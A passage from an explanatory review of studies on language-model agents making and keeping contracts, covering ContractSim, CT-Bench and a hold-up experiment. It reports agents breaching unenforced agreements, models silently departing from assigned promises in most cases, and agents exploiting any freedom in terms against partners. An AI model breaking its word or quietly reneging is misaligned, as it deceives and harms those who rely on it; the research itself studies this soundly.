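With both changes in place, customers earned about as much as a conditional complier, so they mainly lost what they had gained by cheating. Caterers earned substantially less than a conditional complier. They had given up the profits from breach without learning to fulfil contracts efficiently.

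### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is enforcement. An agent that signs a contract in the games of Tewolde and colleagues cannot withhold a payment, whereas an agent in ContractSim can withhold anything. The instructions also differ. Sajja and colleagues told each agent to carry out the contract in the way that maximised its own profit or utility, so an agent could reasonably read the prompt as allowing a breach. The models that Huang and colleagues did not tell to be selfish did much better under unenforced agreements, though they may have been prompted to comply.

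Models also break promises they did not choose to make. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public announcements to nine models in six one-round games. The models departed from these announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and in most of these cases their reasoning contained no acknowledgment that they were breaking a promise. But the announcements were a weak form of agreement, because somebody else wrote them and the models received nothing in return.

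The complexity of the task also matters. A model can check a draft contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma against four outcomes. In CT-Bench it has to compare routes across a board, and in ContractSim it has to plan for 11 weeks of uncertain prices and deliveries. The natural-language results in CT-Bench show that enforcement cannot make up for a contract that covers too few squares.

The studies also differ in who drafts the contract. Tewolde and colleagues let a group choose the best of several drafts, which protects it from a poor draft by its weakest member. In CT-Bench, two copies of the same model have to produce a single contract, and they may overlook the same problems. In ContractSim's compliance tests, the researchers generated the terms, although the agents' prompts described the agents as having negotiated them. The breach rates therefore do not show whether a model is more likely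 to keep an agreement it has negotiated itself.

### A test with newer models

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are newer and stronger than any of the models above. The researchers wrote the contracts themselves and changed only the terms, which makes the effect of enforcement easier to see.

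A seller can adapt a product for one buyer at a cost of 8, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. If they settle the price afterwards, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller will accept because it has already spent the 8 and has no other customer. A seller that foresees this will not adapt the product, and both miss a possible gain. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

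One remedy gives the buyer an option to purchase at 15, with no sale possible otherwise. The buyer will use the option only if the product is worth more than 15 to it, so the seller adapts it and earns 15 − 8 = 7. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and then make its own offer, the original problem returns. Yao and colleagues compared the agents with people in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz:

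| Terms | People who adapted the product | Agents that adapted the product |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, with new offers allowed | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option, with no new offers | 90.9% | 100% |

The agents followed the incentives exactly. When the researchers asked buyers separately what they would offer for an adapted product worth 22, none offered more than 1. Removing the instruction to maximise profit changed none of the sellers' decisions about adapting. When the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted product, no seller adapted it, so the agents were not simply reacting to the word "option".

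This experiment shows that the agents will use any freedom the terms leave them, even where many people would hold back. It does not measure whether they keep their word, because a buyer that lets its option lapse has not broken a promise. The games lasted one round, with no reputation to protect, and the agents could not discuss or rewrite the terms. If they could have drafted their own contract, they might have ruled out new offers, since the seller would then have adapted the product and both would have gained.
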